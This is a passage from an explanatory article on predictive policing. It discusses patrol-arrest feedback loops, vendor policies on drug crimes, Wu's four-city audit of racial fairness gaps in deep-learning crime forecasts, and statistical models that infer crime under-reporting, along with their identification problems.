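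The split depends on the method. The 57% is what remains after subtracting the part due to arrests per hour. Dividing the gap in patrol time directly by the gap in arrests gives 47%. The two figures differ because the transformation the team used to handle neighborhoods with zero arrests keeps the parts from adding up exactly, so "about half" is a safer summary. The direction of cause is also uncertain. Arrests take time, so making many arrests in a neighborhood itself increases the hours an officer spends there.

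If patrol time does lead to arrests, a map of arrests partly reflects where police spend their time. Suppose two neighborhoods have equal drug dealing, and officers make one drug arrest for every 20 hours they spend in either one. If they spend 1,000 hours in the first and 1,200 in the second, they will make 50 arrests in the first and 60 in the second. Dividing arrests by hours would correct for this and give both neighborhoods the same rate. But if officers also search people more readily in the second neighborhood, arrests per hour will be higher there, and the phone data can't show whether the difference comes from the searches or from more dealing.

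The phone data do not show which arrests were for drugs or what officers did during the hours measured. An hour parked outside a school counts the same as an hour stopping pedestrians. Chen and colleagues also did not compare police records with an independent measure of crime. Their study supports one link in the feedback loop, between police presence and the number of arrests, but it does not show that new arrests bring more patrols.

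### Arrests in rich and poor neighborhoods

A 2022 study by University of Chicago researchers measured neighborhood wealth instead of race. They built a model that predicted violent and property crimes in Chicago about a week ahead in squares roughly 1,000 feet wide, leaving out drug offenses because police may be biased in how they document them. They then raised the crime rate in the model and looked at the arrests it predicted.

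As crime rose, predicted arrests increased in wealthier neighborhoods and fell in poorer ones. The researchers suggest that when crime rises, wealthier neighborhoods draw police away from poorer ones. They checked this against actual records, using the increase in crime that comes with warm weather. Between February and summer, crime rose by a similar percentage in rich and poor neighborhoods, but arrests per crime increased in the rich ones and declined in the poor ones.

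The team tested seven more cities, including Los Angeles, Detroit and Philadelphia, but modeled arrests only for Chicago. In the other cities, the model predicted fewer crimes in poorer areas than in richer ones after a simulated increase in crime. This is weak evidence that police had moved elsewhere, since fewer calls from residents could have the same effect. The researchers acknowledged that they had no direct data on where officers were.

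Their finding is compatible with the phone data, which show officers spending more time in Black and Hispanic neighborhoods and, with other traits held constant, less time in richer ones. The phone study measures where officers usually are, while the Chicago study measures how enforcement responds when crime goes up. Police could spend more hours in a poor neighborhood all year and still shift some of those hours to a rich one in July.

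Jiang, Liberatore and Preece (2026) note in *How crime data incompleteness shapes ethnic disparities in predictive policing* that the 2022 study covered only socio-economic factors. Wealth and race overlap in Chicago, but a measure of wealth would group a poor White neighborhood with an equally poor Black one even if police treated them differently.

### Software that excludes drug offenses

In 2016, PredPol's chief executive, Brian MacDonald, responded to the Oakland audit by saying that the company did not predict drug crimes, which he told Mic "can be selectively enforced in different neighborhoods or by different officers". SoundThinking, the maker of ShotSpotter, also leaves drug crimes out of ResourceRouter, its software for planning patrols. Under its *ResourceRouter Crime Modelling Policy* (2023), the company excludes these and most other lesser offenses, including prostitution, to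 avoid runaway feedback loops. According to SoundThinking's *ResourceRouter Frequently Asked Questions*, the software uses no arrest data, relies on types of crime that residents typically call in, and limits how often it sends officers to the same place.

Police departments have not always followed such advice. The Markup's *Crime Prediction Software Promised to Be Free of Biases* (2021) found that PredPol had forecast drug offenses for four agencies at some point from 2018 to 2021. They were in Clovis, California; Piscataway, New Jersey; Boone County, Indiana; and Niles, Illinois. MacDonald said that the company gives agencies guidance but they make their own decisions. Piscataway's police chief did not recall receiving any guidance. Isaac also cites emails from 2012 and 2013 in which a PredPol lobbyist, promoting the software to San Francisco's police, listed drug crime among the offenses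 it could predict.

Lum and Isaac chose drug crime because a public health survey offers an independent benchmark, which is hard to find for burglary in a single city. They did not claim that vendors widely forecast drug crime. Lum argues that the choice of crime does not matter, since any biased record will produce biased forecasts. That is true in general, but the size of the bias matters. The 200-fold gap in Oakland's drug records does not show how uneven its burglary records were, and the finding that Black residents would be targeted at twice the White rate applies only to software that predicts drug crime.

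The urn model gives a rough idea of how much the vendors' rule would help. If patrols discovered 10% of the crimes in the file instead of half, the busiest Oakland area would receive 57.0% of patrols in the first pairing, where its correct share is 56.7%, and 61.6% in the second, where its correct share is 61.0%. If the rest of the file came from victims who reported equally in both areas, there would be almost no feedback loop. MacDonald's claim that PredPol uses crime data "as reported to the police by the victims themselves" is therefore a serious answer to this problem, if it is accurate. But The Markup reported that departments enter incidents from officers as well as the public into the software.

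In *The Logic of Data Bias and Its Impact on Place-Based Predictive Policing*, Brantingham, an anthropologist and co-founder of PredPol, lists four ways a burglary can come to police attention: a call from the public, a visible sign such as a broken window, an officer who catches the burglar, or a stop that turns up stolen property. He argues that the first two bring police into contact with a victim and the last two with a suspect, and that prejudice has opposite effects on the records in the two cases. An officer who takes Black victims less seriously may record a burglary as trespassing or discourage the victim from filing a report, which makes a Black neighborhood look safer than it is. An officer who is harsher on Black suspects may record trespassing as burglary, which makes the neighborhood look more dangerous.

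Excluding drug offenses and arrests removes much of the second kind of error but leaves the first. It also leaves differences in how often victims call the police, which distort forecasts even when officers discover no crimes themselves. Jiang and colleagues illustrated the effect of missing records with Chicago data from 2022 to 2024. When they deleted crimes from neighborhoods where one ethnic group was in the majority, their forecasting model generally underpredicted crime for that group more often and overpredicted it less often. Asian-majority neighborhoods were the exception.

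Patrols can also affect victim reports. Isaac cites a study of 26 large cities in which a 10% larger police force, relative to population, was associated with a 1.5% higher reporting rate for household thefts. If the same relationship held between neighborhoods, the effect on reports would be small. By the phone study's estimate, a neighborhood whose Black share is 50 points higher than another's gets about 18% more police time, with other traits held constant. If both neighborhoods had the same number of household thefts, police would then receive about 103 reports from the first for every 100 from the second.

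The vendors' rule also covers only their own products. Chicago police used arrest data to help compile a "heat list" of about 400 people they expected to be involved in violence. One of them was Robert McDaniel, a 22-year-old Black man with no violent record. A police commander came to his home in 2013 to warn him not to commit further crimes.

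## Crime counts and race in Baltimore, Minneapolis, Austin and Chicago

Forecasting software that ignores drug offenses is still trained on records of burglaries, thefts, robberies and assaults, which may also be more complete in some neighborhoods than in others. Wu, Abrar and colleagues (2023) examined how forecasts based on such records treat residents of different races in *Auditing the fairness of place-based crime prediction models implemented with deep learning*. The numbers below come from the longer version of the audit in Wu's doctoral dissertation, *Fair Urban Crime Prediction with Human Mobility Big Data* (2021).

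### Forecasting the next day's crime

Wu chose four cities with very different populations:

| | Census tracts | White | Black | Hispanic | Asian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baltimore | 200 | 28% | 62% | 5% | 3% |
| Minneapolis | 116 | 60% | 19% | 10% | 6% |
| Austin | 204 | 49% | 8% | 34% | 7% |
| Chicago | 809 | 34% | 29% | 29% | 6% |

The crime records came from the cities' open data sites and cover 2020. Violent crime means murder, rape, robbery and aggravated assault. Property crime means burglary, theft, motor vehicle theft and arson. Because cities usually publish only the nearest street or block for each crime, Wu allowed a 50-meter margin when matching crimes to tracts, so a robbery on a street between two tracts may count in both.

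For each tract, a neural network predicted whether police would record at least one crime there the next day. A neural network is a program that adjusts numerical weights until its predictions fit past data. This one used data from the previous 14 days in the tract and its eight nearest neighbors. Wu trained it on seven months of data, tested it on the following month, and repeated this for each test month from August to December. A tract where the model predicted a crime counts as flagged.

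The forecasts were not very accurate. Wu scored them with the F1 score, the harmonic mean of the share of flags that were correct and the share of crime days that the model caught. A perfect model scores 1. For property crime, the best version scored 0.41 in Baltimore and Chicago, 0.57 in Minneapolis and 0.59 in Austin. For violent crime, the scores ranged from 0.40 in Baltimore to 0.16 in Austin, where few tracts had a violent crime on any given day. If the two shares were equal in Austin, each would be 16%, and about five of every six flags would be wrong.

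In *Enhancing short-term crime prediction with human mobility flows and deep learning architectures*, Wu, Abrar and colleagues (2022) found that neural networks improved the F1 score by at most 2% over logistic regression on the same cities. The fairness results therefore probably depend more on the records than on the choice of a neural network.

### Where recorded crime and race line up

To see whether the records themselves were uneven, Wu compared the number of residents of each group in a tract with the number of crimes police recorded there from August to December. The comparison uses Spearman's rank correlation, which measures how closely two rankings agree. It is 1 if the rankings are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and about 0 if they are unrelated. In this made-up example with five tracts, the rankings nearly agree:

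| Tract | Black residents | Violent crimes | Rank by residents | Rank by crimes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 500 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 900 | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| 4 | 1,500 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| 5 | 3,000 | 40 | 5 | 5 |

When there are no ties, the formula for *n* tracts is:

**rank correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared rank differences) ÷ (*n* × (*n*² − 1))**

The ranks differ by one in four tracts and by zero in the fifth, so the sum is 4 and the correlation is 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. If the last tract had 400 violent crimes instead of 40, the correlation would still be 0.8, because only the order matters. A high correlation therefore shows that crime counts tend to rise with the number of Black residents, but not how steeply.

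These are the correlations for the four cities. An asterisk marks those that are not statistically significant.

| | Baltimore | Minneapolis | Austin | Chicago |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Violent crime** | | | | |
| Black | 0.431 | 0.734 | 0.501 | 0.711 |
| Hispanic | 0.013* | 0.393 | 0.557 | −0.230 |
| Asian | −0.174 | 0.414 | −0.264 | −0.378 |
| White | −0.352 | −0.392 | −0.343 | −0.504 |
| **Property crime** | | | | |
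| Black | 0.267 | 0.210 | 0.265 | 0.483 |
| Hispanic | 0.248 | 0.180* | 0.292 | −0.160 |
| Asian | 0.181 | 0.312 | 0.000* | −0.021* |
| White | 0.121* | 0.287 | −0.020* | −0.054* |

In every city, police recorded more violent crime in tracts with more Black residents and less in tracts with more White residents. The correlations for Hispanic and Asian residents vary by city. In Austin, tracts with more Hispanic residents had more recorded violence, and the correlation is slightly higher than for Black residents. In Chicago, the Hispanic correlation is negative. The Asian correlation is clearly positive in Minneapolis and clearly negative in Chicago. An analyst who studied only Chicago might conclude that Hispanic and Asian neighborhoods have low crime counts, while the same study in Minneapolis would have suggested the opposite.

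Property crime is much more weakly linked to race than violent crime is. In Minneapolis, the correlation for Black residents falls from 0.734 for violent crime to 0.210 for property crime, below the White figure of 0.287. With only 116 tracts, each property crime figure has a margin of error of nearly 0.2, so the figures are too close to rank the four groups.

All four correlations for property crime in Minneapolis are positive, which probably has little to do with race. Wu compared crime counts with the number of residents in each group, rather than using each group's share of the tract or the crime rate per person. A tract with 6,000 people usually has more residents of every group than a tract with 2,000, and more homes and cars to break into. Differences in population size push all the correlations upward, but they can't easily explain why the Black and White figures for violent crime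 have opposite signs.

A group can also have a negative correlation without living in safe neighborhoods. In a segregated city, the groups' figures depend on one another, because a tract with many Black residents usually has few residents of other groups. Chicago's recorded violence was concentrated in tracts with many Black residents. Mostly Hispanic tracts could have less recorded violence than those tracts but more than mostly White ones, which would fit a Hispanic figure (−0.230) that is less negative than the White one (−0.504). None of these figures shows the race of victims or offenders. If someone robs a White commuter in a mostly Black tract, the robbery raises the Black correlation.

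### Four measures of fairness

Wu then asked whether the forecasts treated the groups differently. On each day, a tract is either flagged or not, and police either record a crime there or don't. Adding up the residents of each group in tracts with each of the four outcomes, over all test days, gives four measures:

- **Statistical parity** compares the share of each group living in flagged tracts.
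- **The false positive rate** covers people living where police recorded no crime that day. It is the share of them whose tract the model flagged anyway.
- **The false negative rate** covers people living where police did record a crime. It is the share of them whose tract the model failed to flag.
- **Predicted over actual positives** is the number of people in flagged tracts divided by the number in tracts with a recorded crime. Lum and Isaac's Oakland study is the source of this measure.

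Suppose a city has 10,000 Black and 10,000 White residents, and on one day the forecasts turn out like this:

| | Black residents | White residents |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, crime recorded | 3,000 | 1,200 |
| Flagged, no crime recorded | 1,500 | 1,200 |
| Not flagged, crime recorded | 1,000 | 800 |
| Not flagged, no crime recorded | 4,500 | 6,800 |

Of the 6,000 Black residents in tracts without a recorded crime, 1,500 lived in a tract that the model flagged, so their false positive rate is 25%. For White residents it is 1,200 of 8,000, or 15%. Wu expresses the gap as the minority group's rate divided by the White rate, minus one. Here it is 25/15 − 1, or 67%, and equal treatment would give zero. The other measures follow in the same way:

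| | Black residents | White residents | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | 45% | 24% | +88% |
| False positive rate | 25% | 15% | +67% |
| False negative rate | 25% | 40% | −38% |
| Predicted over actual positives | 1.13 | 1.20 | −6% |

The measures give conflicting results for the same forecasts. The model treats Black residents worse by the first two measures, but by the last it slightly overstates crime in White residents' tracts compared with Black residents' tracts.

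The false negative rate is the hardest to interpret. Wu counts a lower rate for a minority group as unfair to that group, because the model then misses a larger share of the crime where White people live. That makes sense if a patrol is a burden, but residents who want an officer nearby after a series of robberies might consider the lower rate an advantage.

The dissertation's printed formula for statistical parity does not match its definition in words, and the example above uses the definition in words. The formula counts everyone in a tract with a recorded crime, instead of everyone in a flagged tract. In the example, it would give 40% for Black residents and 20% for White residents no matter which tracts the model flagged. Wu's reported parity gaps differ between models, so the formula is probably a misprint and the calculations probably followed the definition in words.

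All the measures except statistical parity also assume that police records accurately show where crime happened. If a house is burgled in a flagged tract and the owners never call the police, the flag counts as a false alarm. Suppose a model flags each of two tracts on 100 days, and each tract has one burglary on 60 of those days. Residents report 80% of the burglaries in the first tract and 50% in the second. The records then show 52 false alarms in the first tract and 70 in the second, although each actually had 40. A high false positive rate may therefore partly reflect unreported crimes.

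### How the forecasts follow the records

In the models that used both crime records and phone data, the false positive rate for property crime was 62% higher for Black residents than for White residents in Chicago and 4% higher in Minneapolis. If the White rate were 20%, for example, the Black rate would be about 32% in Chicago and 21% in Minneapolis.

The correlations for property crime differ in much the same way. In Chicago the correlation is 0.483 for Black residents and −0.054 for White residents, while in Minneapolis the correlations are 0.210 and 0.287. Differences in correlation are larger for violent crime than for property crime. The parity gap between Black and White residents was also at least three times as large for violent crime in all four cities, at least when the model used crime records alone. For Chicago's Hispanic residents, whose correlations are negative, the prediction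 gaps for property crime ran in the opposite direction from those in the other cities.

The two sets of results do not match perfectly. For violent crime, the gap between Asian and White residents in Austin ran in the opposite direction from the other three cities, and the correlations gave no reason to expect this. Wu also compared the two sets by inspection instead of testing the match statistically. The dissertation contradicts itself on false negatives. One sentence says the White rate is lower than the Black rate, but the explanation that follows makes sense only if the White rate is higher.

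It would be surprising if the forecasts did not roughly follow the correlations, since the model learned from the same files. The match does not even require a flaw in the data. Imagine a city where police record every crime. Half of its tracts are busy, with a 50% chance of a crime on any day, and the rest are quiet, with a 20% chance. The software knows these chances exactly and flags the busy tracts every day. If 60% of Black residents and 20% of White residents live in busy tracts, an average day looks like this for every 1,000 residents of each group:

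| | Black residents | White residents |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, crime | 300 | 100 |
| Flagged, no crime | 300 | 100 |
| Not flagged, crime | 80 | 160 |
| Not flagged, no crime | 320 | 640 |
| **False positive rate** | **48%** | **14%** |
| **False negative rate** | **21%** | **62%** |

Black residents have more than three times the false positive rate of White residents, even though the records are complete and the software makes the best possible use of them. The gap exists because more Black residents live where crime is more frequent. It may still be a good reason not to patrol by forecast, because many people in high-crime tracts would see extra officers on days when no crime occurred. But a gap in false positives does not by itself show that the data or the software is faulty.

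### Adding phone data

The main purpose of the research was to improve the forecasts with location data from mobile phones. SafeGraph collected the data from apps on the phones of about 10% of Americans. For each tract, Wu calculated how many people arrived and left each day and how many different tracts, counties and states they traveled to or from. Adding this information raised the best model's F1 score by between 2% and 7%, depending on the city and the type of crime.

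The effect on fairness varied by city. Nearly every gap widened in Baltimore, and most did in Minneapolis. In Austin, 10 of the 24 gaps Wu calculated narrowed, as did 13 of 24 in Chicago. The ratio of Black to White residents in flagged tracts rose by 5.8% in Baltimore's property crime forecasts. In Chicago's violent crime forecasts, that ratio fell by 14.7%, while the ratio of Hispanic to White residents rose by 13%.

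Some of the reported changes look alarming only because the original gap was tiny. One violent crime gap grew 466-fold, but if it began at 0.01%, it would have ended at less than 5%.

Phone data might bring race into the forecasts indirectly if travel patterns reveal who lives in a tract. Wu tested this by using the ten travel measures to predict how many residents of each group lived in a tract. The measures accounted for 82% of the variation in the number of Black residents across Baltimore tracts, but only 32% for Hispanic residents. Yet the gaps for Hispanic residents in Baltimore widened too, so this does not explain which gaps grew. Wu concluded that the model itself was probably exaggerating bias already in the crime data. Another explanation is that the phone data helped the model find more of the tracts where police would record crime, and that more of these were in Black neighborhoods.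 The model did become more accurate in Baltimore, but the audit does not show which explanation is right.

Wu proposed that police departments add phone data if it improves accuracy and at least one of the four fairness measures gets no worse for any minority group. Property crime in Chicago passes this test, although the gap in false negatives grew by 25% for Black residents. In Baltimore no measure passes, and the dissertation suggests that a department there could switch to a model that corrects for under-reporting. The rule is lenient because the measures often disagree and a model has to pass on only one of them.

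Newer forecasting work also combines police records with phone data. *Deep Learning for Crime Forecasting* (Albors Zumel, Tizzoni and Campedelli, 2025) used both for Baltimore, Chicago, Los Angeles and Philadelphia from 2019 to 2023, and added census data on the residents of each area. Census data can give a model the makeup of a neighborhood directly, whereas the model can only infer it from phone data.

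### Do the correlations show biased data?

Wu treats the correlations as a measure of data bias and concludes that bias in the crime records partly explains the unfair forecasts. By that standard, a city's records are unbiased only if the number of Black residents in a tract is uncorrelated with the amount of crime recorded there. But such a correlation is a disparity, which can exist even when police record every crime. The audit did not compare the police records with any outside source. As with Tracts A and B, different mixes of crime and reporting would produce the same correlations.

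Under-reporting, the source of bias that the dissertation emphasizes, might even make the recorded correlation between race and violence weaker than the true one. The dissertation cites research linking low income to under-reporting, and its own model of Mexican municipalities also shows lower reporting in poorer places. Suppose residents of a poor, mostly Black tract report 40% of assaults and residents of a richer, mostly White tract report 60%. If police record 40 assaults in the first tract and 12 in the second, the true numbers are 100 and 20. The first tract then has five times as many assaults as the second, but police records show only about three times as many.

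Under-reporting could create a false link only if residents of White neighborhoods reported a smaller share of the violence they suffered. In the national survey, Black victims reported violent crime more often than White victims in 2023, which gives this some support. But Xie and colleagues found the reverse for minority victims in metropolitan areas with larger Black or immigrant populations. Nobody has measured which pattern holds in individual Chicago neighborhoods, so the direction of the error is unknown.

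The size of the gap in recorded crime would help to narrow this down, because differences in reporting can explain only so much. If a mostly Black tract has five times as much recorded violence as a mostly White tract of the same size, equal true violence would require its reporting rate to be five times as high, such as 60% against 12%. The survey's reporting rates for violent crime in 2023 and 2024 ranged only from 29% to 56% across the four groups. Reporting differences alone could therefore easily explain a gap of 20 or 30%, but would be unlikely to explain a fivefold one. Rank correlations don't show the size of the gap, and the dissertation does not give crime counts by tract or by group.

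Police could also inflate the figures by recording more of the crime they find in Black neighborhoods or by classifying it as more serious. That worry is strongest for drug offenses, which the audit leaves out. The University of Chicago team that studied arrests in rich and poor neighborhoods used the city's violent and property crimes because residents are more likely to report them and officers have less discretion over them. Another group of researchers took the racial pattern in these kinds of records, which the Chicago team had chosen as relatively free of enforcement bias, as a sign of bias. Neither group had an outside count to check against. The extent of any bias probably varies by offense, because officers have much more say over whether a shove during an argument was an aggravated assault than over whether a car is missing.

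Poverty is another possible cause of the correlation. If Black residents of a city are more likely to live in poor tracts, and poor tracts have more violence, the correlation with race will be positive even if race has no separate connection to crime. The dissertation uses tract poverty and unemployment to correct for under-reporting, but does not control for them in the correlations. Correlations within groups of equally poor tracts would have been more informative, though they still couldn't separate crime from reporting, because poverty may affect both.

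Land use matters more for property crime. Wu and colleagues cite the theory that more people and property in a place create more opportunities for crime, as well as research finding that about 5% of street segments account for at least half of the crime in several cities. A tract full of stores may have hundreds of thefts and few residents of any race, which would help explain why several of the property crime correlations are close to zero.

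The phone data offer some support for this explanation. A model that used only travel patterns predicted the next day's recorded crime better than one that used only past crimes, by 1 to 6% for property crime and 2 to 8% for violent crime. Recorded crime thus seems to depend partly on how many people come and go. The evidence is indirect, because travel patterns are also closely related to race in some cities, and the model was still trained on police records of crime.

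Stay-at-home orders in the spring of 2020 changed where people spent their time, and the five months of data behind the correlations began about ten weeks after the murder of George Floyd. Calls per detected gunshot were still reduced in the 13 cities that Ang and colleagues studied, which include Baltimore and Minneapolis. If reporting changed more in some neighborhoods than in others, the 2020 correlations could differ from those of an ordinary year.

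The audit gives stronger evidence about forecasts than about the data behind them. In all four cities, software trained on these records would have flagged tracts for violent crime that held a larger share of the city's Black population than of its White population, whether the cause was crime, reporting or policing. Results for Hispanic and Asian residents varied by city, so software tested in Chicago may treat Hispanic residents differently in Austin. *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction* (2024), a follow-up by members of the same group, tries to reduce such unfairness by modeling the crimes missing from the data.

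Murder counts could have served as a partial check on the data, because the audit includes murder in violent crime and murders rarely go unrecorded. If the correlation between Black residents and murders in Chicago were close to the 0.711 for all violent crime, differences in reporting would probably not explain most of that correlation. A much lower figure would suggest biased records, though murders are so rare that chance alone would weaken the correlation, especially in Austin and Minneapolis. Gunshot sensors offered a second check in the parts of Baltimore and Minneapolis that had them. Burglary and theft have no comparable check, so researchers who want to correct those counts have to estimate reporting rates from a neighborhood's census data.

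## Inferring reporting rates from neighborhood characteristics

No survey or sensor measures the burglary reporting rate of a single census tract. But the census records traits of every tract, and earlier studies have linked some of them, such as poverty, to how often crimes enter police records. Wu and other members of the four-city audit group therefore tried to estimate reporting rates from these traits.

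Their method treats recorded crime as the product of true crime and the reporting rate, each determined by a different set of variables. A computer adjusts the weight of each variable until the product is as close as possible to the number of crimes in the police file. In this work, a crime counts as reported only if it also entered the official data.

### A model of 1,379 Mexican municipalities

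*Addressing Under-Reporting to Enhance Fairness and Accuracy in Mobility-based Crime Prediction* (Wu, Frias-Martinez and Frias-Martinez, 2020) tested the method on property and violent crimes recorded in Mexico in 2011. Most of the municipalities were small, and the average one recorded 265 property crimes that year.

The model estimates true crime from eight measures of where people spend their time, calculated from phone companies' billing records. These measures describe the number, size and spacing of a municipality's busy spots. Its reporting rate for property crime depends on poverty and unemployment. Its reporting rate for violent crime depends on poverty, the ratio of men to women, the ratio of male-headed to female-headed households, and the shares of residents who are adults, who have never married and who were born in another municipality.

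The number of true crimes varies randomly around an expected value, λ, and each crime has a probability π of being in the data. So:

**expected recorded crimes = λ × π**

The logarithm of λ is a weighted sum of the phone measures. The reporting rate has to stay between 0 and 1, so the weighted sum gives the logarithm of its odds, π ÷ (1 − π). The model is Bayesian, which means that it starts with a range of plausible values for each weight, called a prior, and narrows the range as it fits the data. For property crime, the fitted formula is:

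**ln(π ÷ (1 − π)) = 2.71 − 1.59 × ln(poverty rate) + 0.18 × ln(unemployment rate)**

At 5% unemployment, a municipality with 5% poverty has a reporting rate of about 61%, and one with 20% poverty has a rate of about 15%. Higher unemployment slightly raises reporting, although Wu's group expected the opposite.

The group describes four municipalities in detail:

| | Poverty | Recorded property crimes | Inferred true crimes | Inferred reporting rate |
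|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guadalupe | 0.9% | 4,579 | 4,738 | 96% |
| Emiliano Zapata | 5.3% | 9 | 50 | 62% |
| Ziracuaretiro | 25.5% | 20 | 64 | 9% |
| Donato Guerra | 41.5% | 46 | 1,176 | 6% |

The inferred number of true crimes, λ, comes from the phone measures, so it does not equal the recorded number divided by the reporting rate. In Ziracuaretiro, that division would give more than 200 crimes instead of 64.

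Guadalupe's rate is hard to believe. A national victimization survey suggested that only about 12% of crimes in Mexico made it into the records in 2010, so Guadalupe's share would have to be eight times the national one. Wu used the 12% as the prior for the constant in the model's formula. But because of the way poverty and unemployment enter the formula, the constant describes a municipality where both are 1%, which is far from typical. Fitting the model moved the rate for such a place from 12% to 94%, so the survey had little influence on the result.

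In municipalities that the group had left out when fitting the model, its predictions for property crime had a correlation of 0.82 with the recorded numbers, compared with 0.73 for the best of three standard machine learning methods. The difference in property crime between richer and poorer municipalities was 46% smaller in the inferred true numbers than in the recorded ones, and the difference between municipalities with larger and smaller Indigenous populations was 43% smaller. The group concluded that the inferred numbers could guide decisions about crime.

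The accuracy test checks only the product of λ and π, because nobody knows the true number of crimes. The fairness result follows largely from the design. Poor municipalities recorded less crime than rich ones, so a model that assigns them low reporting rates will narrow the difference whether or not those rates are correct. The comparison also uses crimes per municipality instead of per resident, so part of the original difference may exist only because richer municipalities have more people.

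### A neural network with two branches

Wu then adapted the idea to daily forecasts for Baltimore, Minneapolis, Austin and Chicago, the cities in the audit. *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction* presents the network as combining two existing approaches, correcting crime counts before training a model and changing how it learns. The results below are for the version in Wu's dissertation.

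The network has two branches. The crime branch is the forecasting model from the audit, which uses past crimes and phone data from a tract and its neighbors to predict the expected number of true crimes the next day. The reporting branch estimates the reporting rate from census data for the same tracts. For property crime, its inputs are again poverty and unemployment. For violent crime, they are similar to those in the Mexican model, plus the share of residents who cannot speak English. The reporting branch also uses the margin of error of each census figure, since estimates for single tracts are often imprecise.

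Training compares the product of the two branches' outputs with the number of crimes police recorded. If police recorded three crimes and the branches estimated five true crimes and a 50% reporting rate, the prediction would be 2.5, and training would adjust both branches to reduce the error. Estimates of 2.5 true crimes and a 100% reporting rate would give the same prediction and the same error.

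To make its forecast, the network drops the reporting branch and uses only the inferred number of true crimes. It flags every tract where that number is above the city's average for the day. When the average is 0.5, it flags a tract with 0.6 expected crimes even if residents there report so few that police will probably record none.

### Fairness gained and accuracy lost

Wu compared this network with the same forecasting model without the reporting branch. For each city and type of crime, there are 12 gaps, because each of the four fairness measures compares White residents separately with Black, Hispanic and Asian residents. A gap counts as narrowed if it shrank by more than 5%. Accuracy is again the F1 score, measured against recorded crime.

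| | Property: gaps narrowed | Property: F1 score | Violent: gaps narrowed | Violent: F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baltimore | 8 of 12 | 0.405 → 0.386 | 11 of 12 | 0.410 → 0.366 |
| Minneapolis | 11 of 12 | 0.543 → 0.444 | 11 of 12 | 0.331 → 0.287 |
| Austin | 7 of 12 | 0.576 → 0.559 | 9 of 12 | 0.201 → 0.151 |
| Chicago | 7 of 12 | 0.362 → 0.362 | 10 of 12 | 0.286 → 0.215 |

The gains were largest for Black residents and smallest for Asian residents:

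| Compared with White residents | Property: gaps narrowed | Violent: gaps narrowed |
|---|---|---|
| Black residents | 12 of 16 | 16 of 16 |
| Hispanic residents | 12 of 16 | 14 of 16 |
| Asian residents | 9 of 16 | 11 of 16 |

These tallies count a 6% improvement the same as a 60% one, so they do not show how much the gaps shrank. The network also did better on some fairness measures than on others. Gaps in the share of residents living in flagged tracts narrowed in 10 of 12 cases for property crime and 11 of 12 for violent crime, but gaps in false negatives narrowed in only 6 and 9 cases.

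The loss in accuracy ranged from nothing for property crime in Chicago to about a quarter of the F1 score for violent crime in Austin and Chicago. If a tract has many unreported crimes, a network that correctly flags it will be scored as giving a false alarm on each day when police recorded no crime there. The F1 score could therefore fall whether the correction is good or bad. Wu acknowledges that there are no true crime counts with which to check the forecasts.

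The gains look more modest when compared with an alternative Wu tested that does not estimate reporting. It adds a penalty during training when the model predicts different numbers of crimes per resident for minority and White residents. The network with the reporting branch had smaller gaps than this alternative in 65% of cases for property crime but in only 40% for violent crime. For violent crime, the penalty reduced accuracy more than the reporting branch did in every city except Baltimore, and it cut the F1 score in Austin by more than half. For property crime, the penalty reduced accuracy less in every city except Chicago.

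Wu also compared the network with a forecasting model that used only past crimes. The network had smaller gaps in 58% of cases for property crime and 54% for violent crime, with similar accuracy in most cities. Adding phone data had widened many of the gaps, especially in Baltimore and Minneapolis, so some of the improvement may only reverse that effect.

### Many ways to split one number

If police recorded 30 burglaries in a tract, the true number could be 60 with a reporting rate of 50%, or 100 with a rate of 30%. A model can distinguish these cases only by comparing tracts, and the result depends on whether its designer lets poverty affect the number of burglaries, the reporting rate, or both.

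Suppose a poor tract has 30 recorded burglaries and a rich tract has 60. The tracts are the same size, and people travel to and from them in the same way. Each row of the table fits the police file exactly:

| What poverty affects | Poor tract (30 recorded) | Rich tract (60 recorded) |
|---|---|---|
| Only reporting | 100 burglaries, 30% reported | 100 burglaries, 60% reported |
| Only crime | 60 burglaries, 50% reported | 120 burglaries, 50% reported |
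| Both | 43 burglaries, 70% reported | 150 burglaries, 40% reported |

Wu's models include poverty only in the reporting part, so they would give the first row. A model that included poverty only in the crime part would give the second, and would estimate that the rich tract had twice as many burglaries. As with Tracts A and B, more police data would not show which row is right.

The third row illustrates a result that Papadopoulos and Santos Silva (2008), in *Identification issues in models for underreported counts*, proved for models like the Mexican one. If the same variables can affect both crime and reporting, every solution has a counterpart that fits equally well. The counterpart replaces each reporting rate with 100% minus that rate, so 30% becomes 70% and 60% becomes 40%, and changes the number of crimes to match. Poverty lowers reporting in the first row and raises it in the third.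 Papadopoulos and Santos Silva (2012), in *Identification issues in some double-index models for non-negative data*, extended the warning to other data, such as medical spending.

They give two ways to rule out the twin. The first is to know in advance whether some variable raises or lowers reporting, and the second is to have a variable that affects reporting but not crime. Wu's models use the second way and assume that poverty, unemployment and the other census variables have no direct effect on crime.

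Even this may not be enough in practice, as Papadopoulos and Santos Silva showed with an example about German workers. Researchers wanted to know how many job offers 1,962 men had received, but the data included only the offers they accepted. A man's marital status could affect whether he accepted an offer but not how many he got, so in theory there was only one best solution. But two solutions fitted the data almost equally well, and education made men more likely to accept an offer in one and less likely in the other.

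Stoner, Economou and Drummond (2018), in *A Hierarchical Framework for Correcting Under-Reporting in Count Data*, used the same kind of model to estimate how many tuberculosis cases Brazil's health system missed. They found that the data cannot show whether a variable affects true cases or reporting, so the researcher has to decide. They used unemployment to predict true cases, because poor living conditions spread the disease, whereas Wu's models use it to predict reporting. Each choice may be reasonable for its subject, but unemployment could plausibly affect burglary as well as the reporting of burglary.

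According to Stoner and colleagues, the researcher needs either some places with complete counts, where the reporting rate is 100%, or a good estimate of the average reporting rate. For tuberculosis in Brazil, World Health Organization studies estimated the average rate at between 84% and 91% in the years examined. Stoner and colleagues set up their formula so that its constant describes a region with average traits. This lets such an estimate constrain the model, which the Mexican survey figure did not do.

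The same difficulty arises when residents report problems other than crime. *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing* (2022) proves that the number of incidents residents report is not enough to determine their reporting rate. *A Bayesian Spatial Model to Correct Under-Reporting in Urban Crowdsourcing* explains that, without further assumptions, a city cannot distinguish unreported problems, such as fallen trees, flooded basements and rats, from ones that never occurred.

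### When the assumption is wrong

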